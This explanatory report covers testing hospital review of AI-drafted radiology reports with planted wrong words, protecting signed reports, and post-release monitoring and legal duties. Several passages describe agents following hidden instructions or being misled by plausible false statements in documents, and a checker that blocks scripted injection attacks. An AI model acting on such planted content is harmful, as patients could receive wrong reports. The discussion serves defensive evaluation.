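The hospital needs to write the scoring rule for the last step in advance. If the planted alteration changed "right" to "left" and the radiologist signs a report with "right" restored, the process caught it. If the checker flagged "left" and the radiologist dismissed the alert, it counts as a miss. A radiologist might also delete the whole sentence, which removes the wrong side but also the mention of the nodule, so deletions should have their own category. The number of edits is not a reliable measure, because the doctors in the patient-message study often rewrote a draft and left its error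 in place.

The unaltered drafts need the same comparison, since a radiologist may change a correct word to a wrong one. *RadMatch* (Corbière, Machado and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that can help by splitting two reports into single findings, pairing them up and comparing attributes such as side, size and certainty. Radiologists who audited its decisions on 60 pairs of reports confirmed 98.5% of its matches and 93.6% of the errors it counted. A person who knows where the planted words are can check them in a few seconds per report.

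### Planting one believable change

A language model can write the alterations. Rao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *ReXErr*, had GPT-4o add errors to chest X-ray reports. Three radiologists helped define 12 categories of error, including wrong location, wrong severity, false negation and changed measurement. A program checked that each report contained something suitable to change, and the model then received an instruction for each category, often with examples. A clinician read 100 of the altered reports and found 83 plausible. The other 17 contained errors that neither a person nor an AI system would be likely to make, so someone has to read every altered draft before it goes into a test.

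ReXErr's method needs some changes for this purpose. It draws three kinds of error for each report, and its prompt tells the model to alter every sentence if it can. A radiologist who finds one mistake will probably read the rest of the draft more suspiciously, so each test draft should contain only one. The hospital can leave out typing mistakes and repeated sentences, since they rarely affect treatment. It should also fix the number of alterations for each descriptor, because ReXErr chose partly at random from what each report contained, and only 6% to 7% of its reports ended up with a changed measurement. The hospital should keep ReXErr's rule that the model must not swap a word for a synonym.

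Rao and colleagues also found that the model didn't always carry a change through the whole report. In one example, a breathing tube ends 4.3 mm above the fork of the windpipe in the findings but 4.3 cm above it in the impression. A test should include both alterations that leave a contradiction like this and alterations that are consistent throughout the report, because a text checker can catch only the first kind. The hospital should choose which kind to plant in each case and report the results for each kind separately.

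The drafting software's own mistakes on past scans are even more realistic than planted ones, but finding them takes longer because experts have to check many drafts against the images.

### Experts often disagree about errors

An alteration that seems dangerous to the person who planted it may seem trivial to others. To test their program, Corbière and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.8 write three versions of each of 100 CT reports, adding as many as seven errors to each version. They intended every error to matter clinically. Two radiologists then compared each version with the original, without knowing which errors the model had added. Across all the readings, the radiologists logged 1,582 errors and rated only 29% as significant, meaning that the error would change the patient's management or follow-up.

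Some of the logged errors may not have been planted, so 29% only approximates the share of planted errors that mattered. But the radiologists generally logged fewer errors than the model had added, so the true share is unlikely to be much higher. They also agreed less on the number of significant errors than on the total number. On a scale where 1 means two radiologists ranked the reports identically and 0 means no relationship, agreement was 0.40 for significant errors and 0.69 for all errors.

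Experts can disagree even more when they judge a report against the image. Sharma, Reynolds and colleagues (2025), in *Closing the Performance Gap Between AI and Radiologists in Chest X-Ray Reporting*, tested MAIRA-X, a drafting system from Microsoft and the Mayo Clinic. Nine radiologists reviewed reports on 600 chest X-rays, three to each report, without knowing whether a radiologist or the AI had written them. They found 671 faulty or missing sentences, but in 553 of these cases (82%) only one of the three reviewers noticed the problem. In one AI report, two reviewers called the stated position of a catheter tip a critical error but disagreed about where the tip was, while the third left the sentence unchanged.

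The choice of panel also affected the comparison between AI and human reports. At first, 4.6% of the AI reports and 3.0% of the radiologists' reports had at least one critical error. Three senior radiologists then reconsidered every report that anyone had marked as having a critical error and decided by majority. The figures fell to 3.1% and 1.2%, so the AI's rate went from about 1.5 times the radiologists' rate to about 2.5 times.

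Three experts should judge each planted alteration separately before they discuss it. They need the scan to confirm the original word, and the indication (the reason for the scan) to judge how much that word matters. In Corbière and colleagues' scheme, wrongly changing "no pulmonary embolism" is critical if the scan was done to look for an embolism (a clot in the lung's arteries), but routine if the phrase doesn't answer a clinical question. A clinician who acts on such reports should also agree that the change could alter treatment. Eminovic and colleagues had three radiologists set the severity of each error before any AI agent ran. Setting severity first prevents a department from deciding afterwards that the errors it missed weren't serious.

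Rejecting disputed alterations makes the test fairer but also easier. If the experts reject a third of the changed margins, the catch rate covers only the clear-cut ones, so the hospital should publish the number rejected alongside the catch rate.

### Keeping altered reports away from patients

No altered draft should enter the live patient record, even briefly, because another system might copy it before anyone removes it. *A Secure User Interface for Preclinical Evaluation of AI* (Gleason, Kidu and colleagues, 2026) describes a suitable arrangement at Johns Hopkins University for testing AI tools that handle patients' messages. The test system ran inside the institution's firewall, had no connection to the live record and was open only to approved staff. It also recorded which prompt produced each output. A hospital testing radiology drafts should also record the versions of the drafting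 model and the checker, because a result may not hold after either is updated.

Removing patients' names isn't enough to protect their privacy. Gleason and colleagues' software found 95.1% of the identifying details in a checked sample, so they still treated every message as confidential. The software also deleted some medicine names by mistake. In a radiology test, the same fault could delete a date or measurement that the reader needs to catch an alteration. Staff should compare the cleaned drafts with the originals before the test starts.

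The copy should look and behave like the normal reporting system. Clinicians who tried the Johns Hopkins tool asked for more information about each patient, and opening the tool required some familiarity with the programming language Python. A radiologist who has no earlier scans or is struggling with unfamiliar software may miss alterations that they would catch in their usual system. Acosta and colleagues solved part of this problem with software that automatically opened the scan beside the draft. It also recorded when the reader opened each case and signed the report.

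### What to tell the radiologists

Testing readers who haven't been warned about the planted alterations gives a better estimate of how they perform during normal sign-off, though warned readers are easier to recruit and test. Testing unwarned readers without any consent would be hard to defend, because the hospital would be secretly measuring its staff's mistakes.

The clinic experiment by Evans and colleagues offers a workable compromise between getting radiologists' consent and hiding the test from them. All 14 radiologists agreed in writing to join a study approved by an ethics board, but they didn't know which mammograms were test cases. The researchers gave each test case an invented name, birth date and number, and blocked it from official reporting. Radiologists learned that a case was a test only if they tried to file a final abnormal report. None of them said they had recognised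 a test case.

Radiologists using a separate test system will know that a test is under way. The hospital can still tell them truthfully that it is evaluating the drafting software, ask for their consent to withhold some details until the end, and then explain the alterations to everyone. An ethics committee should approve this plan. Managers shouldn't see individual scores, or radiologists may feel they can't safely refuse to take part.

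Readers can also get a clue from how often alterations appear. When half of the reports contain errors, as in the two proofreading studies, readers know what to expect after a few obvious mistakes. A more realistic frequency requires many more reports. At 1%, planting 29 alterations takes 2,900 reports, or 58 working days for a radiologist who reads 50 a day. At 5%, it takes 580 reports and about 12 days, which several radiologists could share. A 5% test will probably overstate the everyday catch rate, though by less than a 50% test would.

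The test should also reproduce normal time pressure. Readers should work through their usual mix of scans in sessions of normal length, including some at the end of a shift. If they spend four minutes on reports that usually take them under three, the measured catch rate will apply to a slower review than patients will get.

The hospital can start cheaply with a short test of readers who have the scans and have been warned about altered wording. If they can't reach the required catch rate, unwarned readers almost certainly won't, and the hospital can fix the process before paying for the longer test.

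### Comparing with reports written without AI

Radiologists also make mistakes when they write reports without a draft, so even a high miss rate doesn't prove that AI drafts make reports worse. To test that, the hospital needs to compare reports written from an altered draft, a correct draft and no draft. Each radiologist should work in all three conditions, with different scans in each so that nobody sees the same case twice. Acosta and colleagues matched two sets of scans by patient age, sex and number of findings, then swapped the sets between readers.

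Suppose the signed report describes a nodule's margin wrongly in 4% of cases without an AI draft, 2% with a correct draft and 40% with an altered one. If 1% of drafts have the wrong margin, the overall error rate with AI is about 2.4% (1% of 40% plus 99% of 2%). Drafting then reduces margin errors overall, even though readers miss the error in 40% of altered drafts. The benefit disappears once about 5% of drafts have the wrong margin.

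The test should compare AI drafts with whatever radiologists use now, such as dictation or a standard template. Corbière and colleagues compared 13 AI models for CT with a fixed template that described every patient as normal. In 38 of 41 comparisons, the model's reports contained more significant errors than the template, so a poor draft can be a worse starting point than using the same normal template for every patient.

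### How many alterations to plant

A trial here is one altered draft read by one radiologist. To show with 95% confidence that the catch rate is above 90%, a hospital needs 29 independent trials with no misses. If the true rate were only 90%, the chance of 29 catches in a row would be 0.9^29, or 4.7%. With one miss, the hospital needs 46 trials.

| Catch rate to exceed | Trials needed with no miss | Trials needed with one miss |
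|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | 8 |
| 80% | 14 | 22 |
| 90% | 29 | 46 |
| 95% | 59 | 93 |
| 99% | 299 | 473 |

A good process can easily fail the smallest test, which requires it to catch 29 out of 29 alterations. A process that catches 95% of alterations has only a 23% chance of passing. A larger test that allows a few misses is fairer, but the hospital must choose its size in advance. If it starts with 29 trials and adds 17 more only if it finds exactly one miss, the chance of wrongly passing a process with a 90% catch rate rises from 4.7% to 7.2%.

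Published catch rates suggest that many departments won't catch close to 90% of alterations, so they will learn more from a test that estimates their rate. If readers catch 60 of 100 alterations, for example, the true rate is probably between 50% and 70%.

All these figures assume that the trials are independent, which is rarely true when the same people read many reports. Suppose one radiologist always checks the side against the scan and another never does. The first could catch 29 wrong sides out of 29, and the hospital would still know nothing about the second. Engineers face the same problem when they test inspectors who look for cracks in metal. NASA has a method that requires 29 flawed specimens, and its guidance treats such a demonstration as a test of a specific inspector using a specific technique. ASTM's *Quantifying Probability of Detection (POD) Using the Binomial Distribution*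 warns that the claimed detection rate may be unsound if the chance of detection isn't constant.

A standard formula gives a rough idea of the loss:

> effective trials = total trials ÷ (1 + (trials per reader − 1) × correlation)

The correlation is 0 if a reader's result on one alteration doesn't help predict their result on the next, and 1 if each reader catches either all the alterations or none. With six readers, ten trials each and a correlation of 0.2, the 60 trials provide about as much information as 21 independent trials. That is too few to show a detection rate above 90%, even if the readers catch every alteration. Adding ten more readers would help more than giving each existing reader ten more reports.

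Giving one altered draft to several readers causes a similar loss, because an alteration that is easy for one reader to catch is easy for the others too. In the clinic experiment, each test case went to only one radiologist. Eminovic and colleagues had 1,638 attempts by AI agents but analysed them as 48 groups, one for each original case. A small department that wants to know only about its own six radiologists can test all six, but it should look at each person's result as well as the average.

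### When two safeguards miss the same errors

Suppose the radiologist misses 40% of altered descriptors and the checker misses 30%. If their misses are independent, 12% (30% of 40%) go undetected. If the radiologist also misses every alteration the checker misses, 30% go undetected, because the radiologist catches nothing that the checker doesn't.

The text checker and the radiologist are likely to miss some of the same alterations because some are hard for both to catch. In a set of 100 alterations, suppose 30 can be detected only by checking the image. The text checker misses those 30 and, in this example, catches the other 70. If checking the image takes effort, the radiologist might miss 20 of the 30 and another 20 of the 70. The checker catches the 20 that the radiologist missed among the 70, but the 20 that both missed still reach the signed reports.

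Multiplying the published miss rates for radiologists and the checker can greatly underestimate how many alterations get past both, because they may miss the same ones. The hospital should therefore count the alterations that both miss. It should also run part of the test with the checker off, because radiologists may read less carefully when they expect software to catch mistakes. If the checker misses 30% of alterations and the radiologists' miss rate rises from 40% to 60%, the share that gets past both rises from 12% to 18%, even if their misses are independent.

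### From a miss rate to a release decision

A percentage is easier to judge as a number of patients. If a hospital produces 100,000 reports a year from AI drafts and 0.5% of the drafts contain an altered descriptor, clinicians have 500 altered drafts to catch.

| Review | Share missed | Missed in a year |
|---|---|---|
| Radiologist alone | 40% | 200 |
| Radiologist and checker, independent misses | 12% | 60 |
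| Radiologist and checker, partly overlapping misses | 20% | 100 |
| Radiologist and checker, complete overlap | 30% | 150 |

The 0.5% is the least certain number in this calculation. Planted alterations can't help estimate it, because the hospital decides how many to plant, so experts have to check a sample of ordinary drafts against the scans. If they find five altered descriptors in 1,000 drafts, the true rate could be from about 0.2% to 1.2%. The rate could also be much higher for some software. In Sharma and colleagues' study, the senior panel confirmed critical errors in 3.1% of the AI reports, although these included omissions.

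The hospital can then set a threshold for each descriptor by deciding how many misses it could accept in a year. The numbers below are invented to show the method.

| Descriptor | Altered drafts a year | Misses the hospital would accept | Catch rate needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation of an urgent finding | 20 | 1 | 95% |
| Side of a finding that may need surgery | 40 | 4 | 90% |
| Size near a treatment threshold | 100 | 50 | 50% |

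Accepting even one missed haemorrhage is uncomfortable, but any release decision means accepting some number of misses, even if nobody writes it down. The surgeons, oncologists and emergency doctors who act on the reports should help choose these numbers, because they know which errors they would probably discover before treatment.

One threshold for all descriptors would be unsafe, since good results for common, harmless changes could hide poor results for negation. If the process fails for one descriptor, the hospital may not have to abandon the software. It could leave the side blank in the draft for the radiologist to fill in, limit release to scans where the process passed, or add a second reader for the dangerous cases.

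In England, hospitals can use the result in a safety assessment they already have to make. NHS guidance says an organisation adopting health software must assess the clinical risks under a standard called DCB0160, and should not adopt technology that fails to meet the required standards. One published example, the *Clinical Referral clinical safety case report*, treats a remaining risk score of 2 or less as broadly acceptable. Such scores usually combine the severity of a harm with its likelihood, and a test with planted alterations can replace a guess about likelihood with a measurement. Hospitals should check which version of the standard applies, because a consultation on improving it was due to close on 11 September 2026, according to NHS Digital's *Clinical Risk Management*.

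### Alterations outside the test

A pass applies only to the kinds of alteration the hospital planted. If reviewers corrected the wrong side in 29 reports, that is no evidence that they would notice a dropped "not excluded", and a test on chest X-rays is weak evidence about MRI. Very rare alterations are especially hard to test because the hospital may not think of them or may have too few suitable scans.

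A person who wants an alteration to go unnoticed can also choose the kind that reviewers usually miss. Suppose readers catch 78 of 80 wrong sides and 12 of 20 wrong margins. They catch 90% of the errors overall, but would catch 60% if someone changed only margins. The person altering the report could also make the change consistent throughout and time it for a busy night.

Eminovic and colleagues' results show that success against one threat can carry over poorly to another. During development, their language-model checker stopped 24 of 25 scripted attacks in which an agent followed hidden instructions. In the main simulation, the misleading documents contained plausible false statements instead of instructions. With both safeguards on, 13.2% of all attempts, including those without a misleading document, ended in a serious error.

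After the main test, a hospital can show the results to a radiologist and a software specialist and ask them to write alterations they expect the review to miss. The hospital should report the catch rate for these alterations separately from the main result and without a confidence level, because someone else may word the alterations differently.

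## Protecting signed reports and finding missed alterations in use

Even if a hospital has tested its review process, radiologists will sign some reports containing wrong words once the drafting software is in daily use, and text can also change after sign-off. Software can find almost any change made after sign-off by comparing the current text with the signed version. Finding a wrong word that the radiologist signed usually means looking at the scan again.

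### How to tell that signed text has changed

A hash is a short code that a program calculates from a text. A toy version could add up each letter's position in the alphabet. "Left" gives 43 and "right" gives 62, so swapping them changes the total. But it is easy to find different words with the same total, such as "right" and "girth". A cryptographic hash function such as SHA-256 turns a report of any length into a code of 64 characters, and nobody has found two texts that produce the same code. Changing a single letter gives a very different code.

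A hash stored beside the report offers little protection against a deliberate change, because whoever edits the report can replace the hash with a new one. A digital signature prevents this. At sign-off, the software signs the hash with a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. A person without the secret key can't produce a valid signature for the altered text.

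Suppose a radiologist signs a report at 10:14 that describes "a solid mass in the left kidney". At 16:40, someone using an administrator's account changes "left" to "right" throughout the copy in the patient record. When the surgeon opens the report the next morning, the record system recalculates the hash and shows a warning because it doesn't match the signed one. The warning doesn't identify the changed word, but the version history keeps every saved text, so a word-for-word comparison with the 10:14 report finds the change in seconds. The access log shows which account made the change and when, but it doesn't prove who was using the account.

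The result is very different if the AI draft already had the wrong side and the radiologist signed it.

| Safeguard | "Left" became "right" after sign-off | The radiologist signed "right" by mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Hash | Doesn't match the signed text | Matches |
| Digital signature | Invalid | Valid |
| Version history | A later version contains "right" | The signed version contains "right" |
| Access log | An unexpected edit at 16:40 | An ordinary sign-off |

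All four safeguards work correctly in the last column. They confirm that the surgeon has the text the radiologist signed, but the signed text names the wrong kidney. A label such as "Verified" could make the surgeon trust the report more, so "Unchanged since sign-off" would be a better label.

The same checks also find accidental changes. HL7's *Canonical Resource Management Infrastructure Implementation Guide*, which covers clinical protocols rather than patient reports, recommends digital signatures partly because IT staff may change a document by mistake and several versions may circulate at once.

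Signatures have practical limits too. Even an extra line break changes a report's hash, so systems that reformat text need to agree on a standard layout before they calculate it. The layout must keep every character that carries meaning, or the hash won't reveal a change from "<5 mm" to "5 mm". Someone who steals a radiologist's login may be able to sign a false report. An administrator may be able to delete log entries, so the hospital should store the log on a system that the reporting system's administrators can't edit. The signature no longer protects the conclusion once a doctor copies it into a letter or an AI tool summarises it.

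### Comparing the draft, the signed report and the received copy

Suppose a scan shows a mass in the left kidney, but the referring surgeon's copy of the report says "right". To find out where the wrong word came from, the hospital needs the AI draft as the radiologist first saw it, the report as signed, and the copy the surgeon received.

| AI draft | Signed report | Received copy | Likely origin of the error |
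|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Right | The draft was wrong and the radiologist missed it |
| Left | Right | Right | Dictation or editing before sign-off |
| Left | Left | Right | A fault in transfer, or a later change |
| Right | Left | Right | The radiologist corrected the draft, but the surgeon's system shows the draft text |

The received copy has to come from the clinician's system, since a second export from the radiology system would reproduce the signed text. The comparison between signed and received copies can run overnight for every report, and any unexplained difference needs investigation. Differences between the draft and the signed report are normal, so staff only need to examine a sample.

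The hospital should also keep the scan request, in case the drafting model copied the error from it. It should also keep the model's version, any alerts from the checker, and the radiologist's responses to them.

Health-data standards provide places to store much of this. HL7, which publishes standards for exchanging health records, describes a method in which a system keeps the original entry and its signature when someone modifies a record, and adds a new entry with a new signature. HL7's widely used FHIR standard has a Provenance record for who created or updated an entry and an AuditEvent record for its use and other activity. In the kidney example, Provenance would show that the radiologist signed the report, and AuditEvent would show that the surgeon opened it.

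HL7's *Digital Signatures*, in the draft of FHIR release 6, puts the signature inside a Provenance resource so that the receiving system can check who signed and whether the content has changed. The draft marks this part for trial use, so a hospital can't assume every product supports it. Before buying, it could ask the supplier to change one word in a test report and show what the surgeon would see.

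### A language model with no internet connection

Nowak, Laß and colleagues (2026) describe a useful design in *Secure On-Premise Deployment of Open-Weights Large Language Models in Radiology*. At University Hospital Bonn in Germany, more than 10,000 employees have access to a language model that runs on the hospital's own server.

Staff reach the system through the hospital's internal network, but the part that runs the model has no route to the internet. A firewall blocks outgoing traffic except to specified internal addresses, such as the server that checks passwords. Another program shuts the software down if a forbidden outside connection becomes possible. Automated tests of these barriers can show staff whether an update has weakened them.

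This design keeps patients' data inside the hospital even if the model or its supporting software contains malicious code. It protects the wording of reports much less, because a corrupted model can write "left" for "right" without an internet connection. Nowak and colleagues suggest that limiting an AI agent to internal databases would lower the risk of hidden instructions, because the agent would process trusted data. But internal databases also contain letters from other hospitals, and in the Charité simulation a plausible false statement in such a document was enough to mislead an agent.

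In a one-week pilot in July 2025, 22 radiologists used the model DeepSeek-R1 with ten ready-made prompts and reported any critical errors, meaning false or missing statements that could harm a patient if left uncorrected. Three of the 16 who had it write a conclusion from their findings saw at least one, as did two of the 18 who had it suggest corrections to a report. None of the seven who had it write follow-up reports saw any. These figures include only errors the radiologists noticed.

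The follow-up prompt gives the model the previous report and the radiologist's notes on what has changed, and tells it to treat anything the notes don't mention as stable. If the radiologist forgets to write down that a nodule has grown, the new report may call it unchanged. Seven users might well not have seen this error in one week. A safer prompt would have the model mark findings missing from the notes as "not mentioned in the notes" and leave the radiologist to check them.

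Two conditions for the hospital's approval would make missed errors harder to investigate. The data protection officer limited the storage of chats to 30 days, and the works council, which represents employees, agreed only if the hospital collected no usage statistics to monitor staff. Both conditions are reasonable, but a wrong word may be discovered a year later, and a department can't calculate each reader's edit rate without data on readers. The hospital could save each draft in the patient record before the chat expires. It could also agree with staff representatives that a small safety team, but not managers, will see edit rates listed by code number.

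### Programs that detect AI-written reports

A program that recognises AI-written text might also help find altered reports. *AI tool can help spot forged radiology reports* (Page, 2026) describes one from the University at Buffalo. The researchers collected 14,000 pairs of chest X-ray reports, with one report in each pair written by a radiologist and the other by an AI model. Some of the AI reports paraphrased real ones, and others were generated directly from the X-ray. The program scored between 92% and 100% on a scale where 0 is no better than chance and 100% is perfect. It also recognised text from AI models it had not encountered before.

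The program separates a report's style from its medical content. For example, radiologists tend to write "lung" where a language model may write "pulmonary vasculature". The program could help an insurer find a wholly invented report, one of the uses the researchers have in mind.

A program that detects AI writing provides very little evidence about whether a report is accurate. It is designed to flag AI paraphrases, even correct ones, so in a department that uses AI drafts it might flag hundreds of accurate reports a day. If someone changes "left" to "right" in a radiologist's own report, the style stays human and the program has almost nothing to detect. A digital signature is better evidence of who approved a report, because it doesn't depend on how that person writes.

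### Monitoring after release

A hospital can look for errors in signed reports by having radiologists re-read a random sample of scans. In the previous section's example, 200 of 100,000 signed reports a year contained an altered descriptor, or 0.2%. A sample of 50 reports a month would include about one of these a year, with a 30% chance of including none. To have a 95% chance of including at least one, the hospital would need to re-read about 1,500 scans. Finding no errors in 600 reports shows only that the rate is probably below 0.5%.

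It makes sense to add a second sample of reports with high-ranking descriptors, such as head CT reports that rule out a haemorrhage. The hospital should report this sample separately, because its error rate won't apply to ordinary reports. The person re-reading should describe the scan before seeing the report. Even then, one reader will miss some errors. In the MAIRA-X study, for 82% of the faulty or missing sentences, only one of the three reviewers noticed the problem.

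Corrections after sign-off are much easier to count, but they include only errors that somebody noticed. For each correction, departments should record the descriptor, how the error was found, how long that took and whether the error was in the AI draft. A department that makes errors easier to report will probably see more corrections at first, even if its reports are no worse.

Edit rates are available for every report, but they are easy to misread. The best version counts only changes to the descriptors in the ranked table. Otherwise the rate may fall because radiologists have stopped rewriting drafts in their own style. Even this narrower rate can fall for opposite reasons. The figures below are invented and are for 1,000 drafts a month.

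| Month | Drafts with a wrong descriptor | Corrected by the radiologist | Signed with the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | 40 | 30 | 10 |
| June, if the drafts have improved | 20 | 15 | 5 |
| June, if the review has weakened | 40 | 15 | 25 |

The edit rate halves from 3% to 1.5% in both versions of June, but one version has five times as many signed errors as the other. A sudden fall just after a software update suggests better drafts, while a slow decline with no update suggests weaker review, but neither is proof. To tell which happened, experts need to compare a sample of the original drafts with the scans. If 4% of the drafts are still wrong, radiologists are catching fewer errors. A sample of 100 drafts would be too small, since it would contain about four errors if review had weakened and two if the drafts had improved. The hospital could also repeat its test with planted alterations.

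Comparing how often radiologists correct drafts can show who may need help. If most correct 3% of drafts for a type of scan and one corrects 0.2%, somebody should check a sample of that radiologist's reports. The low rate may have a harmless explanation, such as an easier mix of patients.

Pathology reports and later scans provide evidence that doesn't depend on another reading of the same image. If a pathologist receives tissue from the left kidney and the radiology report describes a mass in the right, software can flag the difference. If a new scan shows a 12 mm nodule with a calcified rim and last year's report described no nodule, a radiologist can reopen the old scan. A mismatch may also come from a misread image or a mistake in the pathology paperwork, so a person needs to review each one.

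This evidence is weakest for falsely reassuring wording, because the patient may never have the test that would reveal the error. Hospitals can find some of these errors by reviewing a patient's earlier reports after a new cancer diagnosis, but by then treatment may have been delayed for years.

### After someone finds an altered descriptor

Suppose a surgeon notices that a signed report places a mass in the right kidney, but the scan shows it in the left. The patient comes first, so the radiologist confirms the side by phone and issues a correction before anyone investigates the cause.

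Staff then compare the three copies. If the error was in the AI draft, the hospital should turn off drafting for that type of scan and keep the model, its settings and the logs unchanged, because repairing the software straight away could destroy the evidence. If the text changed after sign-off, the source may be a faulty connection between systems or a person with access. The hospital can then stop the transfer or lock the account, and check every other report that passed through that connection or account.

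Finding other affected reports is harder, because most reports that mention a right kidney are correct. Staff can narrow the search by using stored drafts to select every report since the last software update in which the draft named a side and the radiologist did not change it. If 900 of these describe findings that might need surgery, checking each scan for two minutes would take 30 hours. Staff should start with patients who have an operation this week.

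Clinicians may already have copied the wrong word into their own notes, so putting a corrected report in the system isn't enough. Someone should phone the clinician responsible for each affected patient and ask them to read the correction back. Someone should also search letters, AI summaries and other hospitals' records for the old wording. The patient should hear what was wrong, whether it affected their treatment and what will happen next. The hospital should also tell the software's maker, which may need to warn other hospitals.

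### Legal duties in the European Union

The EU's AI Act puts its strictest duties on "high-risk" systems. In July 2026, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for uses listed in Annex III of the Act, and to 2 August 2028 for products already regulated by other EU safety laws listed in Annex I.

The regulation moved machinery to a part of Annex I where most of the Act doesn't apply directly, but left medical devices where they were. An AI drafting program has high-risk duties from the later date, 2 August 2028, if it counts as a medical device and device law requires an outside body to assess it. A model already on the market by then has to comply only if its design changes significantly afterwards, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

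The human-oversight rule is among the postponed duties. The European Commission's *Article 14* requires makers to design a system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, override its output and stop it. The article doesn't set a minimum share of errors that those people must catch. It requires two people to confirm a result only for certain biometric identification systems, so the Act doesn't oblige a hospital to add a second radiologist.

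Hospitals that use AI must already take measures to support their staff's understanding of it, though the European Parliament and Council specified in July 2026 that hospitals need not guarantee any particular level of understanding. At Bonn, employees must complete a course on AI before they can log in.

The Act's cybersecurity requirements for high-risk devices also start in August 2028. Until then, such duties come mainly from the EU's Medical Device Regulation, which requires makers to develop software with information security in mind and to state the minimum IT security measures needed to run it, including protection against unauthorised access.

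*Article 73* (artificialintelligenceact.eu) generally gives the maker 15 days to report a serious incident to the authorities, or 10 days if someone dies. The maker must also inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect the investigation. But the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025) explains that for medical devices, the reporting duty covers only breaches of fundamental rights. An operation on the wrong kidney would normally come under device law's reporting rules instead. The article has applied since August 2026, but it will probably have little effect on medical devices until the rules that classify them as high-risk begin in 2028.

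In draft guidance, the European Commission expects organisations that use an AI system to tell its maker about a serious incident within 24 hours, according to Taylor Wessing. This would be a sensible target for a hospital even where the AI Act doesn't apply.

Some of these rules may change before 2028. The Commission must specify by 2 August 2027 which AI Act duties it will limit because device law already gives equal protection, and human oversight could be one of them. Mondaq's *Life Sciences Outlook 2026* reports that a separate proposal to reform device law would extend the deadline for reporting certain serious incidents from 15 to 30 days. Calea Europeană's *PE sprijină stimularea inovării și dezvoltarea de noi dispozitive medicale* describes the position the European Parliament's health committee took in December 2026, which is not yet law. The committee supported removing duplicate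 requirements for AI devices, but also wanted medical institutions to have rules on documenting and overseeing high-risk ones.

### Legal duties in the United States

US device law has no general equivalent of Article 14. Software that analyses medical images normally counts as a device, so the FDA can examine how clinicians will supervise a drafting program when deciding whether to authorise the program. A checker that analyses only text may not count as a device if clinicians can independently review the basis for its advice.

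Section 524B of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act requires makers of devices that can connect to the internet to give the FDA a plan for handling security weaknesses found after release. Makers must also provide updates and list the device's software components.

Under the FDA's medical device reporting rules, a hospital has 10 working days to tell both the FDA and the manufacturer about a death that a device may have caused or contributed to. It has the same time to report a serious injury to the manufacturer. The manufacturer normally has 30 calendar days to report a death or serious injury to the FDA.

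The security rule of HIPAA, the US health privacy law, also requires hospitals to record activity in systems that hold electronic patient information and to protect that information from improper alteration. Access logs and digital signatures can help with both. The US health department proposed a stricter version of the rule in January 2025, so hospitals should check the current text before buying safeguards.
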